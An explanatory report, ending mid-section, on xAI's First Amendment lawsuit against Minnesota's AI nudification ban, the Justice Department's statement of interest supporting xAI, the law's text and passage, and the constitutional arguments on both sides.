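# The US Justice Department's support for xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification

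## The Minnesota law and the lawsuit against it

On 18 August 2026 the US Department of Justice filed a brief supporting xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law against AI "nudification". The law, House File 1606 (HF 1606), makes companies liable when their software lets a user turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic picture of that person's intimate parts. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The Justice Department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

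A district judge refused to block the law on 4 September, but on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put it on hold while xAI pursues its case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### Nudification and the Grok images

Nudification is the use of software to alter or generate a realistic image so that it shows an intimate part of a real, identifiable person that the original did not show. Typically a user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, often from social media, and gets back a convincing nude or sexual image or video. The results are often sold or end up on the dark web or social media, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*. People faked nudes before AI, but making a good one took some skill with editing software, which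 is no longer needed.

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use inside the social network X, and Grok Imagine, a tool for generating and editing images and videos. Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people in very large numbers, including images of children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had broken the UK's Online Safety Act. The US government was already involved at that stage, on the other side: a commentary in Above the Law, a legal news site, accused the State Department of threatening Britain for considering action against Grok.

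In March 2026, RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, sent a Minnesota House committee testimony about a new image-editing tool on "a prominent social media site". The testimony included an estimate that the tool had produced about three million sexualized images in its first 11 days. RAINN did not name the site, but the description fits X and Grok.

The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists several of the lawsuits that followed. Five children have brought a class action in California, alleging that Grok Imagine turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Two Arkansas families have sued over similar images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has sued over fake images of herself. These are allegations. xAI's policies bar users from making nude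 or sexualized images of real people without consent, and the company has sued users whom it accuses of getting around its blocks.

The bill history in the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606* shows that sponsors introduced the bill on 26 February 2025, roughly ten months before the wave of Grok images on X. When Representative Jessica Hanson presented it to a committee a year later, she talked about apps "readily available in nearly every app store". So the bill did not begin as a response to Grok, even though the state now defends it largely by citing Grok Imagine. This may be part of why the text does not distinguish between an app that exists to undress people and a general image tool that sometimes does so despite its owner's rules, an omission that is the subject of much of the lawsuit.

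### What HF 1606 prohibits

The official text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, adds one section, 325E.91, to the state's statutes and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence."

The main prohibition covers anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". It sets no minimum size, and nudification need not be the service's purpose. The owner must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image or video, which covers self-service tools. The owner also must not nudify one on a user's behalf, which covers businesses that do the work to order. The text does not define "allow", which matters for a company whose filters stop most but not all attempts. xAI reads the law as making it liable whenever a user succeeds.

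A separate clause forbids advertising or promoting any service that does these things. It applies to everyone, not only owners, so a marketer with no control over the software can violate it.

To "nudify" has a two-part definition, and an image must meet both parts:

- Someone has altered or generated the image or video to depict an intimate part that does not appear in an original, unaltered image or video of an identifiable individual.
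- The result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the intimate part belongs to that individual.

An edit does not meet the first requirement if the original photograph already showed the body part, whatever else the edit changed. Cartoons and obviously fake composites do not meet the second.

A person in an image is an "identifiable individual" if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image itself, or if personal information displayed with the image identifies them. The person need not be famous. The definition covers a schoolgirl whom only her classmates would recognise, and someone with an unfamiliar face whose name appears under the picture.

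The legislature took its definition of "intimate part" from section 609.341 of the state's criminal code, which uses the term to define sexual contact. It covers the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The list makes sense in a law about touching, since a stranger's hand on an inner thigh is an assault whether or not the thigh was visible, but when applied to pictures it includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Fortune (2026) reported when xAI sued that this was one of the company's first complaints.

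The law exempts any service that "requires the technical skill of a user" to nudify an image. It defines technical skill as the substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator who directs, shapes or controls the output. The exemption presumably covers a conventional photo editor, where the user has to paint or composite the body by hand, but not a tool that nudifies an image after the user uploads it and types a request. As a result, the law applies mainly to AI, although its text never mentions AI.

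The state and the victims can each enforce the law:

| Who sues | What they can seek |
|---|---|
| The attorney general | A civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, on top of other remedies |
| A person depicted in a nudified image | Up to three times actual damages (including for mental anguish), punitive damages, a court order against the violator, attorney fees, and other relief the court thinks just |

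The attorney general's penalty is a maximum, and a court could impose much less. But it applies to each use, so ten unlawful uses of one tool could cost its owner up to $5 million. A victim can sue in Minnesota if either the victim or the defendant lives there, and can file in their home county. The penalty money goes to services for crime victims. According to *Act Summary Chapter 72*, by the House's nonpartisan research staff (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a later act of the same session changed the account through which the money passes.

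The last subdivision of the Minnesota law preserves the protections of Section 230, the federal statute that limits online platforms' liability for what third parties post, and directs courts to read the Minnesota law consistently with federal law.

As written, the law applies regardless of whether the owner knew of the image or intended it, whether the depicted person consented, or whether anyone shared the result. It has no safe harbor to shield companies that take specified precautions, and it does not penalize the user who makes the image.

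### How the bill passed

The bill sat in the House commerce committee for most of 2025. Hanson, a Democrat from Burnsville, became its chief author on 17 February 2026, and the committee heard it two days later. Three women testified that the same man, someone they had known and trusted, had made sexual images of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. The House judiciary committee took up the bill on 26 March.

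The full House debated the bill on 23 April. Representative Ben Bakeberg, a Republican, tried to add an age-verification requirement for pornographic websites, but his amendment failed 67 to 67. The House then passed the bill 132 to 1, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2026). During the debate, Representative Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, called the images "disgusting" and "vile" but objected that the bill targeted a software manufacturer instead of the people committing the crimes. He also said it would do nothing about people who could make such images without a ready-made tool. Hanson answered that the state does pursue perpetrators, but that the law is too weak to catch many of them and that creating the images is the root of the problem.

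That disagreement came up again in the Senate on 29 April, when Senator Holmstrom proposed an amendment making it a gross misdemeanor for any person to intentionally nudify an image of another person while "knowing or having reason to know" that the subject did not consent. The amendment failed 31 to 34, and the Senate then passed the bill 65 to 0, with all 31 supporters of the amendment voting for it, according to the Minnesota Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026). The proposal shows that questions of consent and knowledge came up on the floor before the bill passed, at least as they apply to users. Its defeat does not show that senators considered and rejected a consent exception for companies, because the amendment would not have changed companies' liability.

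Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on 7 May 2026, effective 1 August. The Senate had passed it on 29 April, according to the Senate's journal. The state's own brief gives that date for the Senate vote in one place but elsewhere says the legislature passed the law on 4 May. The later date may come from the bill's return from the Senate to the House, which LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, lists under 4 May.

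### The lawsuit up to the hearing of 19 August

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. The defendant is Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, in his official capacity as the officer who enforces the law for the state. The case went to Judge Donovan Frank of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota.

xAI brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written and not merely as applied to one party. It could instead have waited for an enforcement action and argued that the law was unconstitutional on those particular facts. A successful facial challenge can invalidate the whole law, but it is harder to win. In free-speech cases, the challenger has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones, which here would include the cases the legislature had in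 mind, such as the photographs of Guistolise and the other women.

On 29 July xAI asked the judge to block enforcement of the law against it before the law took effect on 1 August. It sought either a temporary restraining order, which would block enforcement briefly until the court could hear both sides fully, or a preliminary injunction, which would block it while the lawsuit continued. Frank refused the restraining order on 31 July. He observed that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He set a hearing on the preliminary injunction for 19 August, and the law took effect as scheduled. MPR News (2026) later reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines.

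A preliminary injunction is not a ruling on who is right. Courts in the Eighth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes Minnesota's, consider four things before granting one:

1. how likely the party asking for it is to win the case in the end;
2. whether that party faces irreparable harm without it, meaning harm that money could not make good later;
3. how that harm compares with the injury the injunction would do to others;
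4. the public interest.

The party seeking the injunction carries the burden on all four factors. To block a statute, it must show that it is likely to win, whereas a fair chance can be enough in other cases. A judge can therefore deny an injunction because of delay or a lack of irreparable harm without addressing whether the law is constitutional.

Ellison's office focused its written opposition, filed on 14 August, on that possibility. The brief addressed irreparable harm first and the First Amendment last. The state's lawyers pointed out that Minnesota's ban on prediction markets was due to take effect on the same day as HF 1606, and that opponents of the prediction-market ban had filed all three of their lawsuits by 3 June, early enough for a judge to rule before August.

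Four days later, on the eve of the hearing, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest signed by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward. Such a statement gives a court the US government's views on a case without making the government a party. The judge may find it persuasive or set it aside. It adds no new claim to the case, and the government is not bound by the result as xAI and Ellison are.

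The filing relied heavily on comparisons between HF 1606 and federal law, but xAI did not claim preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, lists the First Amendment as the only legal theory in the complaint. A federal statute could preempt HF 1606 even if the Minnesota law restricted no protected speech. A state law can also be broader than a federal one without conflicting with it, as many are.

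At the hearing on 19 August, Robert Dunn argued for xAI and Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble for the state. Dunn told the judge that the law was too broad and said the legislature could fix it by focusing on consent and distribution, or by adding a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith. Kimble replied that terms of service were not enough, because they have consequences only after someone has made the image and someone else has found and reported it.

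On the same day, the state asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit. According to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026), Ellison argues that any free-speech interest in the images belongs to Grok's users and that xAI has no standing, or legal right, to sue on their behalf. Frank ruled on neither request that day. He took the injunction request under advisement and promised a decision as soon as possible. In the meantime, the law remained in force, including against xAI.

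## What the Justice Department argued

In a statement of interest filed on the eve of the hearing, the Justice Department told Judge Frank that the federal government shares Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery. It objected to how the state had written its law, The Next Web reported. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, signed the statement.

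### The comparison with federal law

The department argued that Minnesota already had help from federal statutes aimed at the same harms when it passed HF 1606. One is the PROTECT Act, a 2003 law against child sexual abuse material that also covers some computer-generated images. Another is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in 2025. It makes publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, a federal crime and requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule.

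The department also argued that federal law is narrower than HF 1606. Federal law requires that a person act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers depictions of adults only if they did not consent. HF 1606 has none of those limits. It can make a company liable even when an adult uses its tool on their own photograph, a case with no clear victim.

The department's lawyers also wrote that Minnesota's definition of "intimate part" is broader than the federal definition of an "intimate visual depiction". Their example was an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which they said HF 1606 would cover and federal law would not, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The example is effective because hardly anyone would call such a picture sexual abuse. Raw Story described Minnesota's definition as "broader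 than federal law allows" in its summary of the argument, but in the sentence it quoted, the department claimed only that Minnesota's definition is broader than the federal one. A federal definition does not normally limit what a state may prohibit under its own law.

The comparison also helps xAI under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law on speech, which requires a state to show that it chose the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. If Congress could address the same harm with a law that requires knowledge and doesn't restrict consenting adults, Minnesota needs a reason for leaving those limits out. News accounts do not report the department making the point to Frank in those constitutional terms, but it fits closely with the changes to the law that xAI's lawyer suggested at the hearing the next day.

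The weakest part of the comparison is the claim that federal law already addresses the same conduct. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is mainly about publication, and its removal rule depends on someone finding the image and reporting it. HF 1606 applies as soon as the software makes the image. If a man makes fake nudes of an adult neighbor and keeps them on his own computer, he has probably not violated the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the company whose tool he used may have violated the Minnesota law. The federal statutes therefore show that a legislature can write a narrower law against these images, but not that such a law would achieve Minnesota's goal of stopping people from making them.

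### The AI race and the fifty standards

The department also tied the case to the Trump administration's AI policy. Its lawyers said the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security", according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. They cited executive orders that call for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones".

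The compliance argument is serious. A company usually offers the same image tool nationwide. If every state writes its own definition of an intimate part and its own rules on consent and knowledge, the company has to build separate versions, follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, or pull out of some states. xAI partly chose the last option when it said it would suspend features for Minnesota users. A small developer would be worse off, because a few maximum penalties could bankrupt a start-up even if its filters stopped nearly all prohibited images.

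The Justice Department had already adopted this reasoning in the memo that set up its AI Litigation Task Force, a group of lawyers who challenge state AI laws. The memo quotes a warning that state-by-state regulation creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". xAI is not a typical start-up. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it earlier in 2026 and has set aside $500 million for possible liabilities from pending lawsuits, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*. But xAI has brought a facial challenge, so the law's effect on smaller companies is also relevant.

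The national security argument is much weaker. Raw Story described the department as arguing that HF 1606 threatens national security, but the passage it quoted is a general caution to states. The news accounts mention no evidence that a ban on one kind of image editing would slow development of the AI systems that matter in competition with foreign rivals. The department could answer that image editing is now one feature of a general AI product, so large penalties for it take money and attention from the company's other products. That is possible, but the same would be true of any large liability an AI company faces, including for pollution or fraud.

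Another difficulty is that the department urged restraint on Minnesota for the sake of a single standard that Congress has not yet enacted in this area. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no preemption clause, so state laws on nonconsensual intimate images can work alongside it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers.

### What the department did not ask for

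The department's lawyers described what they saw as the problems with HF 1606 but did not ask for an injunction, leaving the remedy to Frank. They also did not ask to make the United States a party, so it could not demand evidence from the state or appeal if xAI lost. None of the news accounts mention the department claiming that federal law preempts HF 1606 or saying outright that the law violates the First Amendment.

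The department had asked for much more in two other cases involving xAI that year. In April it announced a motion to intervene in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, with a constitutional claim of its own. It also sought to enter a pollution lawsuit against xAI in Mississippi. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, Woodward and other officials asked the court to let the government in "as of right as a plaintiff" and then dismiss the whole case with prejudice, which would prevent the people who had brought it from suing again on the same claims.

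Most headlines about the Minnesota filing left out this difference. The Next Web wrote that the department "is backing xAI", Gizmodo that it had thrown its support behind the company's fight, and Raw Story that it "sides with Elon Musk". These descriptions are fair, since the department filed in time for the hearing and everything reporters quoted from the filing helps xAI, apart from the acknowledgment of a shared goal. But someone who read only the headlines would probably assume that the department had asked the judge to block the law. *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026), published by Mealey's, was more cautious. It accurately described the filing as "comparing and contrasting" state and federal law, but did not indicate which side the comparison favors.

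### How much weight a statement of interest carries

The Justice Department makes these filings under section 517 of title 28 of the United States Code, which allows the attorney general to send any officer of the department to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a lawsuit in federal or state court. The government does not need a claim of its own or any money at stake.

The department routinely files statements of interest, so its filing in Minnesota is not remarkable in itself. The Antitrust Division's *Statements of Interest* lists filings from May to July 2026 in disputes involving a New York hospital, a board that certifies doctors, an oil company and an insurer.

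Section 517 does not require a judge to defer to the department's views, so Frank could treat the filing much as he would a brief from any other knowledgeable outsider. Courts decide whether a state law violates the First Amendment and what a federal statute means. Foreign relations are a partial exception. In *Republic of Austria v. Altmann*, a 2004 case about paintings stolen by the Nazis, the Supreme Court wrote that the government's reading of a statute merited no special deference, but that its view of how a particular case would affect foreign policy might. The department's reference to a race with adversaries sounds a little like foreign policy, but *Altmann* was a lawsuit against a foreign government, and this is a dispute between a state and an American company over fake nudes.

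Musk lost a motion in an earlier case despite a federal statement of interest supporting him. Federal antitrust officials filed that statement in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Ferguson, then a member of the FTC, called it a "Statement of Interest Supporting Elon Musk" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. Law360's collection of court papers from the case includes the government's statement and Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which the judge denied that March.

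Frank also denied the injunction, on 4 September. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). That finding suggests he gave little weight to the warning about economic security. The comparison with federal law bears mostly on whether xAI is likely to win in the end, which Frank did not discuss, according to AI Challenge Watch. The legal newsletter All Rise News called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well as for xAI. That is true politically, though the department had not asked for the injunction.

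### Policy or favor

Critics suspect the department was helping a friend of the president. Klasfeld, who writes All Rise News, called Musk "Trump's biggest donor" and asked whether the government was protecting national and economic security or doing a powerful ally a favor. Klasfeld also brought up Woodward's earlier career in private practice, where he represented a co-defendant of Trump's in the classified documents case. Trump's political action committees paid Woodward's firm an estimated $1.4 million to defend people close to Trump.

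Representative Hanson, the bill's chief author, went further in an interview with All Rise News and linked the filing to the administration's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein case. She based this link on what she called "coincidences".

The Mississippi pollution case is better evidence of favoritism than either Woodward's former clients or Hanson's coincidences. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines at a data center, using the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reported that the government tried in June to end the suit. In *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, its director of enforcement, Laura Thoms, accused the department of trying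 to "shield" Musk's company from accountability for illegal pollution.

According to The Washington Times (2026), Woodward defended that motion on constitutional grounds, saying that the executive branch, not private groups, has ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law. He also said the department was protecting national security and promoting American energy and innovation. The administration's campaign against state AI laws cannot explain the Mississippi motion, because the NAACP was suing under a federal statute. A wider policy of getting data centers built could explain it. Thoms herself described the department's aim as protecting "wealthy tech companies", a larger group than Musk's businesses.

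Earlier official actions support the policy explanation for the Minnesota filing. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the department to challenge state AI laws that he considered a burden on American innovation, and Raw Story reported that the department's lawyers invoked that order in their statement. The department's AI Litigation Task Force followed on 9 January 2026, four months before Governor Walz signed HF 1606 and more than six months before xAI sued. The associate attorney general is its vice chair, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026). Woodward therefore had an ordinary official reason to sign a brief about a state AI law, regardless of who his former clients were.

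The department's first intervention against a state AI law was also on xAI's side, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement about that case did not mention the task force, but says the intervention "could well be a product" of Trump's order. The department may have sided with xAI twice partly because xAI chose to sue both states. If it wants to weaken state AI laws by supporting existing lawsuits, and one company brings those lawsuits, it will repeatedly support that company. This is only a partial explanation, because the department can also sue states directly.

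The department's filing in a copyright case gives a better test, because it most directly benefited OpenAI, a company Musk has sued. On 1 September, two weeks after the Minnesota filing, the department filed a statement of interest in the consolidated copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) includes a copy of the statement. Woodward signed it, as he had the Minnesota filing, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case, Warns AI Training Restrictions Threaten* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the statement appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the copyright cases over AI training.

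The department claimed a strong interest in a "robust and competitive artificial intelligence industry" and described AI as critical to national security, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright litigation. The department also warned that if developers had to pay for licenses, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford to train language models. This warning resembles the concern about start-ups in the task force memo.

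The OpenAI filing is hard to explain as a favor to Musk, although xAI also trains language models and would benefit from a ruling that such training is fair use.

In New York, the department also took a clear position on the law, telling the judge that training language models on written works is "exceedingly transformative", which favors fair use, and calling one of the copyright holders' main theories of harm "deeply flawed". In Minnesota, it only compared the laws. If the department had wanted to help Musk as much as possible, it could have asked Frank to grant the injunction with very little legal downside. The political downside might have been greater, since only one Minnesota legislator had voted against the ban and Trump had signed a federal law against the same kind of images.

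On this evidence, a general policy of protecting AI companies explains the Minnesota filing better than a personal favor to Musk does. Both could be true, since officials may pursue a policy more eagerly when it benefits an ally. The motive doesn't affect whether the department described HF 1606 correctly. Groups with no apparent reason to help Musk also had concerns about the law's reach, including the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group.

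## xAI's free-speech argument and Minnesota's answer

xAI does not defend nudification. Its lawyers told Judge Frank that Minnesota was trying to guard people against "real harm" and had a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes from spreading without the consent of the people in them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office treats this as a concession that the state's interest is compelling, which would satisfy half of strict scrutiny. xAI's wording was a little more guarded. The passage the state quotes is about "dissemination", and xAI argues elsewhere that the state has a different interest when somebody makes an image and never shares it. Frank read the concession more broadly. In the ruling of 4 September, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted the same day, he wrote that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing the "generation" of these images.

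The dispute is therefore about the means Minnesota chose. xAI's argument has four steps:

1. Making an image is speech.
2. A law that burdens a tool for making speech burdens the speech itself.
3. HF 1606 applies or not depending on what an image shows, so a court must use strict scrutiny.
4. A narrower law could protect people from the same harm, so HF 1606 fails that test.

Minnesota mostly does not dispute the first step, but it contests the other three. It also argues that xAI is the wrong party to bring the claim, and that the company has not shown that the law threatens enough lawful images to justify striking down all of it.

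No court has ruled on these arguments. Frank denied the injunction without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The appeals court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order of 2 October, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal may now clarify some of the constitutional limits on AI regulation.

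### Whether an AI-made image is speech

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2011 support the first step. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and wrote that the First Amendment applies equally to laws on creating, distributing and consuming speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, it struck down Vermont's limits on using pharmacy records to market drugs, and treated both creating and sharing information as speech. xAI needs this point because HF 1606 applies as soon as a tool produces an image, whether or not anyone publishes it.

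Under settled law, pictures are generally protected speech, including a rude pencil drawing of a naked senator. There are exceptions for child sexual abuse material and for obscenity, a narrow category of sexual material without serious value. Minnesota's lawyers list "revenge porn" as another exception, citing *Minnesota v. Casillas*, a 2020 decision of the state's supreme court. That overstates the decision. The court upheld Minnesota's revenge-porn law because the law survived strict scrutiny. It did not hold that the images have no constitutional protection.

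AI also raises the question of who is speaking, since a user types a short request and the software composes the picture. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar who was about to join the University of Minnesota's law school, said the company, the person who writes the prompt and the person who receives the result might each have rights. He thought it clear that companies have rights in expressive technology, and guessed that courts would weigh all three interests. He expected clear guidance to take quite a few years.

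The recipient's interest may matter most. The Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information as well as to express it. A user could rely on that right even if a judge decided that the picture had no human author.

The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 decision by a federal trial judge in Florida. A mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. Minnesota cites the case because the judge treated the chatbot app as a product and let product-liability claims go ahead. She also wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output, which is close to what Minnesota says xAI cannot do. Her ruling does not bind courts in the Eighth Circuit.

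Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a separate 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about state laws on social media. She asked, but did not decide, whether the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about posts if the company has handed those decisions to an AI system.

Courts have been more willing to protect AI-made images once a person posts them. In 2025 a federal court blocked much of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Kosseff told MPR News that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California, because California restricted political speech and intimate images are easier to regulate. Since the California law regulated the distribution of finished material, the ruling supports the first step of xAI's argument but offers little guidance on companies that supply the software.

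Minnesota's own election-deepfake law is still in force, but this gives the state limited support because neither of two challenges to the law had produced a ruling on whether a state may ban this kind of deepfake. In the first, a federal judge refused to block the law in January 2025 because the only plaintiff with standing had not shown irreparable harm, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed. Musk's social network X brought the other. According to FindLaw, a judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim, and its First Amendment claim was on hold.

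### Whether the law regulates speech or a tool

For the second step, xAI relies on *Minneapolis Star & Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax did not mention any article or opinion, but it still burdened the press because newspapers need paper and ink to print. xAI argues that penalties on an image generator burden the images in the same way.

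The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that the newspaper was itself a speaker, as were the political donors and religious canvassers in two other cases xAI cites, while xAI only supplies software that other people may use to speak. The office cites xAI's own complaint, in which xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product" and describes its output as images "that users create". It adds that xAI has not identified anything expressive about Grok Imagine apart from what its users ask for.

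That is a fair reading of the newspaper case, but a supplier can still have a First Amendment claim. The plaintiffs in *Brown* were trade groups for companies that make and sell games, and courts have long protected booksellers, who mostly sell what other people have written. If Minnesota had taxed the ink suppliers instead of the newspapers, the effect on the press would have been much the same. Whether an image generator is enough like a printing press for xAI to have such a claim remains unsettled.

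Minnesota compares it to a lock pick. Its lawyers cite a line of cases in which courts looked at what software does and not at what it expresses:

- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The order was aimed at the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc.
- In *Green v. US Department of Justice* (2024), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected a facial challenge to the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It compared selling tools for that purpose to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores.
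- In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the appeals court in Philadelphia considered computer code for 3D-printed guns. Minnesota describes the court as having found the code not expressive.

The state also cites a March 2026 order in which a Hennepin County trial court allowed Minnesota to sue TikTok over addictive features on the theory that designing them is conduct.

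These cases show that selling software is not automatically speech, but they fit HF 1606 imperfectly. A ban on breaking digital locks applies regardless of what the disc contains. A printed gun is dangerous because it can fire, whereas Grok Imagine produces a picture, and the harm comes from what the picture shows. *Corley* is also less helpful than Minnesota's lawyers suggest, because the court held that computer code can be speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function. A court that followed *Corley* would still have to test the Minnesota law under the First Amendment.

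The free-speech argument depends heavily on how the tool is described. xAI describes a general image editor that people use to make coloring pages and restore family photographs, while Minnesota describes only the nudification function, which it says has hardly any legitimate use. An xAI employee stated in a declaration that the company can selectively switch off the image-editing feature, which supports the state's view that the law prohibits only one feature of the product.

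But a legislature can describe almost any restriction on an image generator as a rule about features. If a state barred AI companies from offering software that can depict the governor, that would also be a rule about a feature companies could switch off, yet a judge would be very unlikely to treat it as a regulation of conduct. HF 1606 has a far better purpose, but the feature it prohibits is also the ability to make a certain kind of picture.

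### Which level of scrutiny applies

The third step depends on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona town had stricter rules for signs directing people to an event, such as a church service, than for political signs. The Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if its text distinguishes speech by its message, and that strict scrutiny then applies even if the government's motive is innocent. xAI argues that HF 1606 is content-based because nobody can apply it without checking whether an image shows an intimate part.

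Minnesota's lawyers argue that even if the law regulates images, it is content-neutral, mainly because the legislature wanted to prevent sexual victimization, not to suppress an idea. They cite an older Supreme Court decision that called the government's purpose the controlling consideration, and they compare HF 1606 to nude-dancing bans that courts have upheld because of the dancing's effects on the surrounding area. But under *Reed*, a good purpose does not save a law whose text distinguishes by content. The comparison with nude dancing is also strained, because cities justified those bans by pointing to crime around the clubs, whereas a nudified image harms its subject because of what viewers see in it.

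They also argue that HF 1606 treats everyone alike. It applies equally to fake nudes of politicians and pop stars. This helps their case because it shows that the legislature was not taking sides in a political argument, but a law can be content-based without taking sides.

Minnesota has better support in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), where the Supreme Court treated a sign rule as content-neutral even though an official had to read a sign to apply it. The rule distinguished signs advertising something on the same site from signs advertising something elsewhere, so the official read the sign only to determine location. But an official applying HF 1606 would look at a picture to find out what it depicts, which is closer to *Reed*.

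The state's lawyers also invoke a rule that gives governments more freedom to draw distinctions within a class of unprotected speech. That rule would help the state if HF 1606 covered only child sexual abuse material and obscenity, but the law also covers other images, including some whose subjects agreed to them.

If a court accepts that the law regulates images at all, it will probably apply strict scrutiny, as xAI argues it should. Minnesota's case for intermediate scrutiny therefore depends mainly on its claim that the law regulates a tool.

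Free-speech advocates do not always want strict scrutiny for AI laws. xAI is also challenging a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their systems, and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in that appeal urging a relaxed standard. It argued that disclosure gives the public accurate facts about a commercial product. That reasoning does not apply to a law that stops people from making certain pictures.

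### Whether HF 1606 could survive either test

Under intermediate scrutiny, Minnesota would have to show that it has a substantial interest that it would achieve less effectively without the law, and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It would not have to show that the law is the least restrictive option. The Supreme Court used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* in 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

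The first half should be fairly easy for Minnesota. Other laws work only after the fact, and prosecutors need a culprit they can identify and bring to court. RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

On the second half, the state's lawyers argue that HF 1606 forbids a method but leaves the resulting picture lawful. An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera, and a satirist can still use a conventional photo editor because the law exempts tools that require skill. The lawyers borrow an example from *Green*, where the challengers imagined a teacher who needed to break a DVD's digital lock to show a clip in class. The court answered that the teacher could use an ordinary DVD player and fast-forward. This is a respectable argument under intermediate scrutiny, although only people who know how to use an image editor could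 still make satire quickly and cheaply.

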